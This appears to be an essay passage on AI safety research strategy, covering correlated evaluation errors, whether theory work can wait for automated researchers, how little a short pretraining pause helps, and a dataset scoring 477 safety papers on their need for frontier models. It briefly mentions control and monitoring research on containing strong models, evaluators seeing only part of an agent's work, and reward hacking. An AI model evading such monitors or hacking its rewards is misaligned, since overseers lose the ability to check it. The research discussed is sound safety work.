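Suppose 20 experiments all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors were independent, there would be practically no chance that all 20 were misleading. If they all relied on one grading method, and that method had a 5% chance of being useless, that chance would be at least 5%, and 20 more experiments with the same method wouldn't bring it below 5%.

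This argument supports patient theoretical work only if theory can expose the shared mistake, which some of it can. Anyone who plans to trust automated researchers should know beforehand about Lang and colleagues' result on evaluators who see only part of an agent's work. But human theorists also share assumptions, and a wrong one can mislead everyone who builds on their theory.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can reliably check research they couldn't have produced themselves. If they can, most slow theoretical work can wait until AI is able to do it; otherwise, researchers must first spend years learning to recognise bad arguments. The evidence so far favours automation where results can be checked with a benchmark or proof checker, but there is little evidence about choosing the right definition or assumption. Under short forecasts, a theory program with useful intermediate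 results is therefore much easier to justify than one that is useful only once its final theorem is complete.

### What a pause would buy

Developers could also lengthen the window by slowing down. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run delays one company by about two months. Even if every frontier developer waited as long and nobody made up the lost time afterwards, a program's chance of arriving in time at m = 4 would rise by only about 3% in relative terms, from 17.7% to 18.2% for the ten-year program. Doubling the chance would take a four-year pause.

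Two months is enough time to apply a finished tool. The automated researchers needed two days for each fault, so a developer could run several rounds before training resumed. The 2026 pauses may therefore help methods that are nearly ready, but do almost nothing for a new theory.

A longer pause would help only if safety researchers could make progress without newer models. One analyst tested this in 2026 using 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored the contributions from 1 (no AI model needed) to 4 (impossible without a frontier model's abilities or access to one), leaving 44 unscored for lack of evidence. The analyst counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top quarter by citations per year.

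| Score | All 477 scored | 96 highly cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: no model, or a weaker one, was enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3: stronger models helped but weren't essential | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4: a frontier model was essential | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Theory needed frontier models least, with all 43 of its contributions scoring 1 or 2. Control and monitoring had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%, because a weak model can't properly test methods for containing a strong one. Most kinds of safety research could therefore continue during a long pause, although some would be less realistic.

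The scoring is rough. The analyst checked ten contributions by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on five. The other five scores differed by only one level, and none of those disagreements involved a 4. Even under instructions that deliberately favoured high scores, only 5% of a sample of 100 fell in the top category. The dataset excludes unpublished work inside companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably greatest.

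Highly cited papers scored higher, but that doesn't prove that stronger models made the research better. Frontier developers contributed to 36% of the papers with known affiliations but 52% of the highly cited ones, and their papers may attract attention for other reasons.

The scores also don't measure usefulness. The paper by Skalse and colleagues that defined unhackable rewards received a 1 because its proofs required no AI model. It would have received the same score no matter how many developers had read it or used the definition.
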